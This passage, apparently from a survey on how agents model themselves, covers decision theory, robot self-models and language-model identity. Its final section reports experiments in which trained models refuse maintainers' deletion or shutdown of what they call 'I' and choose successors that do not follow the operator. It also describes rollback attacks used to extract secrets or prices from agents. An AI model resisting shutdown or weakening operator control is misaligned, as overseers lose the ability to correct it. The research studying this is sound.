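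This looks safe, but A takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if A takes the $5 it gets $5, and if A takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof that A's search is long enough to find.
2. A then finds that proof, or another that favours the $5, and takes the $5.
3. A therefore gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, and A does not take the $10.
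5. So if P has such a proof, P is true.

Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. A can follow the five steps above because they use only its program and the rules. P therefore has a proof, and if the search is long enough, A finds it and takes the $5.

Everything A has proved is true, but "if A takes the $10 it gets nothing" is true only because A does not take the $10. A's mistake is to read that sentence as a forecast of what would happen if it did.

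One repair is to add a rule that if A ever proves it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. The second step of the argument then fails, because a proof of P no longer guarantees that A takes the $5. A might also have proved that it won't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. To rule this out, A would have to prove that its own proofs never contradict one another, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do so. If the system is consistent, A never has to apply the rule.

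Meulemans and colleagues use the term "grain of uncertainty" for a similar safeguard that their agents need. An agent must give every action a nonzero probability, because calculating what would follow from an action it is certain not to take would mean dividing by zero.

### When an action is poor evidence

A small probability makes the question meaningful, but the answer may still mislead. Suppose a robot facing the two notes takes the $10 only when a power surge disturbs its computer, which happens about once in a thousand runs and does $8 of damage. Otherwise it takes the $5. In the robot's records, taking the $10 leaves it with $2, and taking the $5 leaves it with $5. If it treats its own action as evidence, as the embedded agents do, it keeps taking the $5. The records are accurate and will stay so as long as the robot acts on them. But taking the $10 doesn't cause surges, so if the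 robot decided to take it, it would end up with about $9.99 on average.

Planners that learn from somebody else's records can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a crate blocks the short corridor on 60% of days, so taking the corridor earns an average of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 points. The robot's logs were recorded while a human operator drove it. The operator could see the crate from a balcony and used the short corridor only on clear days, so in the logs the corridor always earns 8. A planner that learns one joint model from these logs will treat its own decision to take the short corridor as a sign that the corridor is clear. It will expect 8 points and get 3.8 on average. This planner can correct its model when it runs into crates, whereas the robot with the power surges never sees evidence against its belief.

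Causal decision theory avoids both mistakes. A causal version of the embedded agent would reweight its universes when it receives observations but not when it acts. It would give the corridor a 40% chance of being clear whatever it was about to do. It would also take the $10, but it would defect against its copy.

Ideally, a planner would count its action as evidence only about things that depend on the same calculation. The copy runs that calculation, so whatever makes the agent cooperate makes the copy cooperate too. The surge bypasses the calculation, and the operator used information that the planner doesn't have. A detailed enough self-model could represent these differences. For example, if the robot can detect that its power supply is steady, it knows that taking the $10 would not mean a surge this time. A better self-model can therefore fix some errors of self-prediction, though the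 robot has to know which details matter.

### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter studied a simpler agent of this kind, called Joint AIXI. It uses the universal simplicity weighting, without an oracle, to predict its actions and observations as one sequence. Its own behaviour is uncomputable, so its hypotheses have no grain of truth. To see what could go wrong, they considered a very simple environment in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back.

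AIXI's model of the environment learns to predict the correct digit whatever the agent does. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI's model gives to the correct digit does not converge to 1.

The model assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong digit. If we rescale the probabilities of the two digits to add up to one, the model eventually predicts any deterministic, computable environment correctly, whatever the actions. For example, if the model gives 0.7 to the correct digit, almost nothing to the wrong one and the rest to the sequence ending, rescaling raises the 0.7 to nearly 1. Wyeth and Hutter do not expect the result to extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

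The proof lets an adversary choose the harmful sequences of actions, which are uncomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter have therefore shown that AIXI's usual guarantee does not carry over to Joint AIXI, but nobody knows whether the agent would behave badly in practice. They regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as a neat solution, because its hypotheses include the process that generates its own actions.

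### Should a deliberating agent predict its choice?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should assign probabilities to the actions it is choosing between. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that it should not. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If a rational agent is certain that it will choose the best option, and can already work out which one that is, it can conclude that it will not take the others. On Levi's view, the others are then no longer options, so the agent has nothing left to deliberate about.

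Spohn argues that if probabilities are the odds at which someone would bet, bets on one's own actions give absurd results. Suppose Anna is choosing between tea and coffee, and coffee is worth $1 more to her. A ticket that pays $10 if she drinks tea is worth up to $9 to her, because she can buy it, drink the tea and give up only the extra dollar. A ticket that pays $10 if she drinks coffee is worth the full $10. Read as probabilities, these prices mean she is 90% certain that she will drink tea and 100% certain that she will drink coffee. The prices depend on what she can bring about, so they don't measure what she expects to do.

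Alan Hájek and James Joyce defend assigning probabilities to one's own actions. Hájek replies that betting is an unreliable measure of belief in general, so an agent may have a probability even if a bet fails to reveal it. Anna's friends can estimate how likely she is to choose tea, and so could she an hour earlier. It would be strange if her opinion disappeared as soon as she started to decide. She may also need it to form other opinions. If her brother usually copies her order, her probability that he will drink tea depends on how likely she thinks she is to order it.

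Joyce accepts that beliefs about one's present choice are unusual, because the decision can make them true. A person who is free to choose doesn't have to base such a belief on past behaviour. But he sees no reason to forbid them, and causal decision theory sometimes needs them to calculate what each option is worth. Suppose a reliable predictor puts a crate in whichever of two equally long corridors it expects the robot to take. A clear corridor is worth 8 points and a blocked one is worth 1. If the robot is 60% confident that it will take corridor A, then A is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 and B is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2. That is a reason to switch to B, but B's advantage shrinks and then reverses as the robot becomes more confident of taking B. The two corridors are worth the same, 4.5 points, only when the robot thinks it is equally likely to take either.

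For artificial planners, the disagreement matters less than it first appears. Levi and Spohn object to predicting the choice an agent is making now, not the choices it will make later. Self-AIXI could follow their rule, because the formula for Q compares the available actions without using the probability of any of them. It uses probabilities only for the later actions. The embedded agent could not, because it works out what each action would indicate by asking how probable each universe made that action. Whoever builds a planner that should cooperate with its copies in this way has to side with Hájek and Joyce. (Spohn himself later defended cooperation between such players, and Meulemans and colleagues took the idea for their equilibria partly from him.)

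### Planning around one's later selves

Both sides can agree that a planner may predict its later choices. Sometimes it should expect to dislike them. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent keeps to its plans over time only if it discounts the future exponentially, by the same factor for each step of delay. Animals, including people, tend to discount hyperbolically. For example, suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and can have either 6 points on day 10 or 10 points on day 12. On day 0 the later reward is worth 10/13 (about 0.77) and the earlier one 6/11 (about 0.55), so the agent plans to wait. On day 10 the earlier reward is worth 6 and the later one 10/3 (about 3.3), so it takes the 6 points.

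An agent that foresees this can restrict its later selves, as people do when they put the alarm clock across the room. It can also choose only among plans that its later selves will carry out, which is another of Strotz's suggestions. The robot does this when it avoids the short corridor because it expects to stop at the ramp.

Later selves can also fail each other even when they all want the same thing. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a series of players, one for each moment. Each player sees the history, makes one choice, and has beliefs about how its successors will respond. All want to maximise the agent's total discounted reward. The agent is "locally rational" if no player could expect a higher total by changing only its own choice.

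A locally rational agent can still do badly. Suppose the choices at each step are worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the discount factor is 0.9. The player at each step chooses the 1 if all its predecessors did and the 0 otherwise, and it knows that its successors will follow the same rule. Choosing the 1 leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, while choosing the 2 leads to 2 points now and nothing afterwards. So every player chooses the 1, and its beliefs about the others are correct. If they had all chosen the 2, the total would have been 20.

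The threat is the weak point, because if one player did choose the 2, the next would have no good reason to carry out the punishment. Taking 2 points is better than taking none, even if every later player takes none. Game theorists usually exclude equilibria that depend on threats like this. The essay suggests they may be worth keeping, because people do sometimes punish themselves and each other when it brings no benefit, and an agent that deeply distrusts itself might do so too. One of its examples is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He stays up late working because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early.

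An agent may also distrust its earlier selves. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes somebody with a crippling fear of poisoned food. At every meal, checking seems worth the small trouble, but a lifetime of checking is worse than never checking. The most attractive plan is to check just this once and never again, but making that exception gives the person's later selves no reason to trust the rule, so the only stable patterns are to check every meal or none. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski extends trust between an agent's successive moments to moments of different agents. On that approach, the robot's trust in its later self and its trust in a copy in the next corridor are the same kind of problem.

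The 2026 essay conjectures that a stable identity can replace all this reasoning. A recovering alcoholic doesn't usually calculate how one drink would change her predictions about her later behaviour. She thinks of herself as sober and expects her later selves to respect that. The identity works as a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that people can all keep to without negotiating. The hoped-for theorem would state that some classes of locally rational agents can be seen as respecting a shared identity, so that they no longer need to work out each other's beliefs. In the simplest case, the identity would be an intention to repeat a fixed cycle of choices, like a daily routine. A commenter on the essay adds that a consistent self-model would make an agent's future actions easier to predict and plan around.

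Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a stable identity need not be a good one. The essay notes that the agent in its example could be said to identify as paranoid. In the version with 0, 1 and 2 points, that identity keeps the players at a total of 10 points when they could have had 20. If each player instead treated its choice as deciding what all of them do, as an updateless agent would, it would compare a total of 10 with a total of 20 and choose the 2.

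## Experiments with game players and robots that must find their own body

Most of the agents in the proofs so far need an oracle or unlimited computing time, so the proofs cannot show how much a self-model helps a machine that has to act within a minute. Psychologists and roboticists have tested this more directly. Some gave people and programs a body to control without telling them which body it was, and others damaged a robot and timed how long it took to walk again.

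### Which character am I?

In *The computational self*, the philosopher Paul says that people find their place in the world much as a player solves "the avatar problem" in a video game. They match what they see and feel against pictures of themselves from the outside. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) tested this ability with simple video games called self-finding tasks. To play effectively, the 124 participants had to work out which of several characters was theirs.

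Suppose the warehouse robot's overhead picture shows four identical machines. One obeys the robot's commands, and the other three each move one step in a random direction every second. When the robot sends the command "left", its own machine moves left and each of the others does so with probability 1/4, so there is a 42% chance that the robot can identify its machine after one command. That chance rises to 82% after two commands and 95% after three. Every command is equally informative here, so no player could find itself faster. An ideal player spends two or three moves on the search and then plays as if it had been told which machine was its own.

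People came close to the ideal in the 2023 games. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a neural network by trial and error, were far from it, although they excel at much more complicated games. A likely reason is that such an algorithm learns by adjusting its network slightly over many rounds. If the player is always the character in the top left corner, the network can learn to steer that character and never has to find it. If the player's position changes from round to round, the network has to learn how to test which character it controls and store the answer until the round ends. These results cover the algorithms of 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

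*Reverse-engineering the centered self* offers a formal model of what people do in similar games. The standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world, the partially observable Markov decision process, does not explicitly represent an agent solving a problem from its own point of view. The new model adds a level at which the agent first settles on a representation of itself and its world, and then plans within it. This explained some features of people's behaviour that rival models did not, in particular the difficulty of searching through possible ways to represent a problem. The self-finding games supplied the candidates, but in other settings an agent may have to think of them first.

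### Language models in a grid

A 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, gave language models a similar task. A model had to reach a goal in a grid without being told which object in the grid it controlled. People solve this in two steps, by identifying their character and then moving it to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o also identified its character efficiently, and its performance was nearly optimal. o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did not do this efficiently. o3, another reasoning model, did, and the paper attributes its success to more advanced training methods, such as teaching a model to backtrack. Three models are too few to establish this. o4-mini was also a small model, so its failure might be due to its size rather than its reasoning.

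Tests from 2026 use newer models but do not isolate the search for oneself as cleanly. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) includes a preliminary check, over 15 combinations of game and difficulty, in which a model must find its avatar in a description of the game and return the coordinates, which it could do without making a move. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a harder problem to eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, using twelve grid games that 32 people had learned to play in a brain scanner. The models received the colour and position of each object, but no explanation of what the colours meant. They had to discover which object they controlled, what the others did and how to win. In one log, DeepSeek V3.2 works out which object it controls.

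Botos and colleagues measured how quickly each player discovered how to win a level, how many moves it took to win the same level again, and how many levels it eventually solved. For discovery, they compared the number of moves each player made before a first win with the number people made, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

| Player | Distance from people's discovery times | Typical moves to win again | Levels solved |
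|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | 75% |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA, which infers explicit rules | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| DDQN, a deep reinforcement learner | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |

The reasoning models needed about as much experience as people did to discover how to win, while DDQN needed orders of magnitude more. But models that learned at a human pace did not necessarily get as far as people. DeepSeek V4-Pro's discovery times were the most similar to people's, but it was not among the three models that solved the most levels. DeepSeek V4-Flash, whose times were the least similar of the eight models, came second with 59% of levels solved. Some models also replayed their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

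These figures also don't measure how much of the difficulty came from finding the avatar. Every kind of player did worse on games that require several sub-goals in sequence or cooperation with other characters, and a model can lose such a game even after correctly identifying its avatar. The comparison of levels solved is rough, because people had only 60 seconds per level, while the models had a limited number of moves and some general hints about how grid games work. EMPA started with a hand-written list of the kinds of rule a game could have.

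### A planner with a labelled self

A designer can also build in the self-representation. *Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction* (Nachkov, 2024) does this with SubjectZero, a version of MuZero that plays Pong. Nachkov was mainly interested in a computational criterion for consciousness, but SubjectZero is also an example of a planner with an explicit self-model.

SubjectZero stores three learned lists of numbers, one for each paddle and one for the ball, and a separate component estimates where each object is on the screen. SubjectZero adds to its own paddle's list a prediction of how the game is going, which is −1 if the ball has got past its paddle, 1 if the ball has got past the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. It then searches through possible futures as MuZero does.

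Nachkov found that SubjectZero learned Pong easily and located the paddles and the ball accurately. When it simulated moving up, the positions it predicted for its own paddle moved up too. MuZero also simulates futures, but it represents them as numbers that do not directly give the position of anything. SubjectZero's plans are therefore easier for people to read. The comparison does not establish whether it plays better, because Nachkov gives no side-by-side scores and writes that performance still depends on how well an agent models its world.

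Even a higher score would have been hard to attribute to the self-model, because Nachkov trained SubjectZero to locate objects using their true positions, extracted from the game's memory, and MuZero doesn't receive that data. SubjectZero also never has to find itself. Nachkov chose which list receives the extra signal, and the player is always the paddle on the right. If somebody switched the controls to the left paddle, the label would be wrong, and the design has no test that would check it.

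### How a robot works out its own shape

A robot's body changes more often than the controls of Pong do, because parts bend and break. The four-legged robot of Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, worked out its own structure by moving and sensing the results. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, describe the method step by step:

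1. The program keeps about fifteen candidate models, each a simulation of a different possible body.
2. It tries 36 possible movements in every simulation and picks the movement whose result the models disagree about most.
3. The real robot makes that movement, and the program records how far its body tilts.
4. The program alters the models to fit everything recorded so far, and returns to step 2 until the robot has made 15 movements.
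5. It then searches inside the best model for a way of walking, and the robot uses what it finds.

Step 2 chooses movements for which the models predict different results, because a movement cannot show which model is wrong if they all predict the same result. If one model predicts that raising the back leg will tilt the robot to the left and another predicts a tilt to the right, raising the leg once will show which is wrong. In an interview with Scientific American, Bongard compared the process to natural selection, since the models that predict well multiply and the others die out. The intact robot moved by throwing its body forward, rather like an inchworm, and it hobbled after Bongard cut off one of its limbs.

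Lipson's group has since taught robots much more detailed models of themselves. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, used one ordinary camera and an arm with four joints. The camera photographed the arm as it moved through its whole range in nine-degree steps. From 10,000 of these photographs, a neural network learned to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. During training, the program used the network's output to draw the silhouette that the camera should see, compared it with the real one, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. The network was never told which points the arm actually occupied.

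The trained network can replace the equations that engineers normally write by hand to describe an arm's movements. To reach a target, the program adjusts the joint angles until the predicted tip of the arm is at the target. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects any posture in which the predicted body overlaps the obstacle. With this method, the arm traced a spiral and moved around obstacles.

Hu and colleagues then replaced one link with a bent one. The camera pictures stopped matching the self-model's predictions, which revealed the damage. More training on new pictures restored the self-model's accuracy. They tried this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pictures. They did not measure how well the damaged arm reached its targets or compare it with an arm that had no self-model, so the experiment does not show how much the new model helped the arm to act.

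The setup also made the arm easier to find. The arm was black and blue, stood against a plain background and was the only thing moving, so the program could cut it out of each picture by its colour. The colour served as the pointer that a map lacks. If a second arm of the same colours had been in view, the program would have had to check which arm followed its commands, as in the arm-waving test.

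Other robots learn about themselves without an outside camera. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a model that predicts a robot's movement from its motor commands and its own camera's view. The model implicitly accounts for the robot's weight, its friction with the ground and the delays in its sensors, and a planner can use it for different goals. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) continues the line of work that began with the four-legged robot. It describes a method that learns the axes of a robot's joint movements and uses them for control.

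### Recovery without a diagnosis

A damaged robot can also recover without finding out what is wrong with it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) compare their robot to an injured animal that tries different ways of limping until it finds one that hurts less. The robot has six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each of its gaits.

Most of the work took place before the robot was damaged. Over about two weeks, a computer tried 40 million gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. It sorted them by the share of time that each leg spent on the ground, in steps of a quarter, and kept the fastest gait of each type. Five values for each of six legs make 5⁶ = 15,625 types, and the computer found gaits for about 13,000 of them. The result is a map from types of gait to predicted speeds.

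When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the real one. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After a single trial, and ignoring errors of measurement, the rule is

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the gait tried),

where the similarity is 1 for the gait that the robot tried and close to 0 for gaits unlike it. Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for the best gait, but the robot manages only 0.05 because the gait relies on a broken leg. A gait with a similarity of 0.9 and a simulated speed of 0.38 falls to 0.38 − 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.065. A gait with a similarity of 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.30 falls only to 0.265, so the robot would try that one before the first. One failure has removed a whole family of gaits from consideration, although nothing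 in the program represents the broken leg. In later choices the robot also favours gaits whose speeds are still uncertain. It stops when it has found a gait that reaches at least 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. The speeds after recovery are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After trial and error (m/s) |
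|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Recovery typically took eight trials and just over a minute. The damaged robot walked at 53% to 75% of the best speed it had found with all its legs working. The method also worked for 14 kinds of damage to a robotic arm, usually in less than half a minute.

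The map is a self-model in the sense used here, because it records what one particular body can do, and each trial updates it. The robot doesn't need to know what has broken, but it does rely on a detailed simulation of its intact body, which Cully and colleagues note could come from engineers or from a method like Bongard's. When they removed the map and searched directly among the 36 numbers, the standard version of their search method found no gait that worked. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) also starts from a simulator of the intact robot, which generates hundreds of possible behaviours in advance. The robots recovered most of their ability to move while carrying on with a task among obstacles, and nobody had to put them back at the starting point between trials.

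### Faster recovery or better recovery

Koos and colleagues compared methods with and without self-models on the same six-legged robot. Their own method, T-Resilience, uses a simulation of the intact robot and never corrects it. The robot makes 25 short trials to learn which kinds of gait the simulation predicts badly. It then looks for a gait that is fast in the simulation and of a kind the simulation predicts well. For example, if a leg is broken, a gait that holds it in the air will work much as predicted.

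They also tested a version of Bongard's method, which tries to work out the robot's new shape. It found no working gait in any of the three damage conditions. Sometimes it inferred the wrong body, and sometimes a gait that worked in its simulation made the real robot fall over or walk backwards. The test may have been unfair to the method, because Koos and colleagues were promoting a rival, ran each condition only five times, and relied on the robot's own noisy sensors, whereas an outside camera had measured the 2006 robot's tilt. Even so, by their account only half of the 2006 runs had produced a correct self-model.

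The more informative comparison was with a simple local search, which has no self-model. It starts with a random gait, changes it a little, tries the result on the robot and keeps any improvement. After about 20 minutes, T-Resilience had found gaits that carried the damaged robot 1.1 to 2.8 times as far as those found by local search. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five kinds of damage. For the other two, a shortened leg and a missing hind leg, five runs were too few to show that the self-model had helped.

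These results were measured after a fixed time, so they show how quickly the robots adapted, not whether a robot without a self-model would still be behind after a day. Koos and colleagues cite earlier robots that recovered by learning directly on their damaged bodies. A four-legged robot with a broken leg needed about 670 trials over two hours, and a damaged snake-like robot needed about 600 over ten hours. Cully's robot needed only eight trials, but it also required two weeks of computing beforehand, which has to be done once for each robot design. The robots and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

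None of these experiments trains robots with and without a self-model until both stop improving, so the effect of a self-model on final performance remains an open question. In practice, final performance is hard to separate from learning speed. The undamaged robot's fastest gait, a third faster than the engineers' own, came from 40 million simulated trials. At three seconds each, those trials would take almost four years on a real robot, and its legs would wear out long before then. A slow learner might eventually find an equally good gait, but a robot that has to leave a burning building can use only what it learns within the next minute.

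An old self-model helps less when the damage changes the body a lot. After the loss of a hind leg, about half of T-Resilience's 25 trials tipped the robot over, and the program ignored those trials, so it learned nothing from them. For such damage, Koos and colleagues suggest rebuilding the self-model with Bongard's method and then using T-Resilience to find where the new model is still wrong.

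## What language-model agents take themselves to be

An engineer can check a robot's model of its own leg by looking at the leg, but a language-model agent has no body to inspect. Its core is a neural network that continues a text and consists of a large file of numbers, called weights. Engineers turn the network into an agent by adding software that gives it a goal and a record of events so far, carries out the commands in its reply, adds the results to the record and repeats. The network keeps nothing between replies, so this record, called the agent's context, has to hold whatever the agent needs to remember.

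A language-model agent's "I" could refer to the weights, the instance (one run with its own context), or the persona (the character that training and instructions produce). *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, adds three other candidates: the whole system of model, tools and memory, the lineage of successive models, and all the instances running at once. Suppose one language model drives twenty robots in the warehouse, and tonight the owner will delete its weights and install a newer model with the same character. If the agent is its weights, it will cease to exist. If it is the persona, it will continue in the new model. If it is an instance, it would have ended when its robot finished the round, even without the deletion.

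### Bargaining under rollback

Operators can also copy an instance mid-conversation, edit its context, or roll it back. Douglas and colleagues argue that rollback changes how an agent should act even if its goals are the same as a person's. Suppose a stranger wants the agent to reveal a door code, and each attempt has a 5% chance of working. A person who sees through one attempt can refuse and remember the stranger. But if the stranger can roll the conversation back after every refusal, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure may be higher, because the stranger can learn from each refusal the agent explains, while the agent remembers none of the attempts.

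Haggling has the same problem. Suppose the agent is allowed to sell storage space for £400 or more. A buyer offers £300, rolls the conversation back, offers £310, and keeps going until the agent accepts. The buyer now knows the agent's lowest price, but the agent's record shows only an opening offer of £400. A better defence is a fixed policy, such as refusing every opening offer below £500 without giving reasons. The buyer can still find the limit but can't argue the agent past it. Douglas and colleagues conclude that agents in this position should give less away in each exchange and make fewer decisions case by case. An updateless agent would do so anyway, since it chooses one policy for every conversation it might be in.

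Promises are difficult too, because the instance that should keep a promise may have no record of it. But these difficulties come from how companies sell the systems. A company that runs a customer-service agent is unlikely to let customers rewind it, so the agent can bargain more like a person.

### Asking models which identity they prefer

Douglas and colleagues also measured which identities models prefer, using a method explained in a follow-up by another author, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*. A model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, describes what the model is. The model then sees several alternative descriptions under neutral labels such as "Identity A" and rates, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each. Models gave the lowest ratings to an alternative that described the model as its weights but contradicted itself.

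The follow-up paired six coherent identities with contradictory versions and collected 29,400 ratings from five models. Every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory version, even though no model saw the two together. But when a model's own system prompt contained a contradictory identity, that identity received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons and the second highest in the other 12. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o rated the assigned identity highest on average in every comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 usually pointed out the contradictions, but sometimes dismissed them as deliberate insertions and endorsed the rest of the identity.

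The ratings therefore reflect both a preference for coherence and a tendency to approve of whatever the prompt says, and this tendency makes it hard to know what a model would count as itself without a prompt. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* also reports the original paper's finding that GPT-5.2 preferred descriptions of itself as a tool or mechanical process, while Claude models preferred to be functional agents with coherent intentions. The essay suggests that training may have taught GPT models to play down a rich self-model. The ratings are consistent with this, but they would look the same if GPT-5.2 had only learned a particular way of talking about itself.

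### Changing what "I" refers to

An assigned identity can also affect choices. In another of Douglas and colleagues' experiments, an AI assistant with a goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that changing the identity in the assistant's system prompt altered the results about as much as changing its goal.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed the identity by training instead. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five things "I" could refer to: the weights, the instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues stated what the model is, what counts as the same individual, and when that individual ends. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed or implied a desire, a value judgement or an intention. They trained five open models on each set, then gave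 the trained models and the originals a series of choices.

In one test, a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things without affecting the others or the model's performance. In another, the maintainer proposed to shut down the model's deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to either an identical or an unrelated substitute. The table gives averages over the five models. The second column shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model refused to let the maintainer end what it had learned to call "I".

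| "I" refers to | Rise in refusals | Counts an identical copy as itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
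| Instance | 52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The training did not make the models more protective in general. Of the 20 figures for refusals to end something other than "I", 14 went down. A model taught that it was its weights usually refused to let a maintainer delete every copy of them, but usually accepted deletion if an identical deployment survived elsewhere. Orseau's formal agents also choose differently about copying and deletion depending on what they count as themselves, but Orseau wrote each agent's definition of value by hand. The dialogues here defined only "I", so the models must have picked up the assumption that one's own end is bad from somewhere else, perhaps from human writing.

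Some of the results come close to repeating the training text. The text for the weights identity stated that anything with the same weights is "you", so the answers about identical copies are unsurprising. Approval of new copies is less expected, since nothing in the dialogues implied that more copies would be better.

Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the untrained models chose a successor that follows the operator, while those that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of cases. In a different test, these three groups gave the successor whatever they identified with in about 96% of their choices. That result is weaker evidence for an effect of training, because the untrained models kept their preferences in 98% of cases.

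These were all multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each model only once on each identity. The results show that a theory of identity can change a language model's stated choices when every option serves the task equally well, but not whether one identity makes a model better at the task.

### Talking like a stable self

All this assumes that the agent has a stable identity for training to change. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents lack one, for four reasons. The network stores nothing from one reply to the next. Its output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A small change of wording can produce a very different reply. The network receives everything as text, including the description of the agent, so no firm boundary separates the agent from what somebody has written about it.

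The first reason applies to the network more than to the agent. A chess program also forgets everything if nobody saves the position, but we don't usually conclude that it has no state. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that supplying earlier text makes an agent more consistent, but they object that somebody has to select and summarise that text, and can drop or alter a commitment. They recommend measuring how serious this practical weakness is in each system.

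Perrier and Bennett's *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes five measures. Identifiability is how reliably an agent gives its assigned name and role. Continuity is how well it recalls earlier parts of a session, and consistency is how similarly it answers rephrased questions. Recovery is how far it returns to its original state after someone has misled and then corrected it. The fifth measure, persistence, compares the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals in successive sessions. If Fₜ is the description in session t, d is the distance in meaning between two descriptions, and d_max is the largest distance between any two sessions, persistence is the average of

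1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / d_max

over each session and the next. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Suppose the distance is 0.1 between sessions 1 and 2, 0.3 between sessions 2 and 3, and 0.4 between sessions 1 and 3. The two terms are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If every distance were a tenth as large, the score would still be 0.5. Now suppose another agent has eleven sessions and moves 0.1 further in the same direction each time. Its largest distance is 1, so every term is 0.9 and the score is 0.9. This agent ends up much further from where it started than the first but scores higher. The formula measures how gradual the changes are relative to the total range, so it can't establish that an identity has lasted.

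Perrier and Bennett's experiments tested one small model, GPT-4o mini, so they are more a demonstration than a survey. The agent scored zero for identifiability in all of the first tests, yet it often planned well when it had the right tools. In the persistence experiment, it scored perfectly with and without memory retrieval, but its plans were worse with retrieval. The planning tasks do not seem to have depended on the agent's name.

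An agent can also recall every fact about itself and still fail to use them together. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) separate these two abilities by recording which facts are active, meaning present in a form that can affect the next reply, at each step of the agent's work. Suppose the warehouse agent should always have three facts available: it drives machine 7, delivers parcels, and must keep off wet floors. If researchers divide its record into windows of three steps, weak persistence is the share of windows in which each fact is active at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all three are active at the same step.

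If the software supplies the facts one at a time in rotation, weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is zero. The agent could correctly answer questions about its machine, its job and its rules in turn, but the rule about wet floors might be missing at the step where it picks a corridor. Perrier and Bennett prove the general point with two rules, one active only on even steps and the other only on odd steps. The agent will fail at any decision that needs both rules, even if it recalls each one perfectly.

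Strong persistence is closer to what a planner needs, but it can miss failures too. A window counts as a success if the three facts are active together at any step, even if the agent chose its corridor at a different step. A builder would have to check whether the facts are active together when the agent acts, and then whether they affected its choice. The paper defines these scores but doesn't measure them in real agents.

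### Predicting one's own success

An agent that decides whether to attempt a task, ask for help or give up needs an estimate of its own ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested what happens when this estimate is wrong. They offered a model nine programming tasks, one after another. Each task paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. On average, accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per offer.

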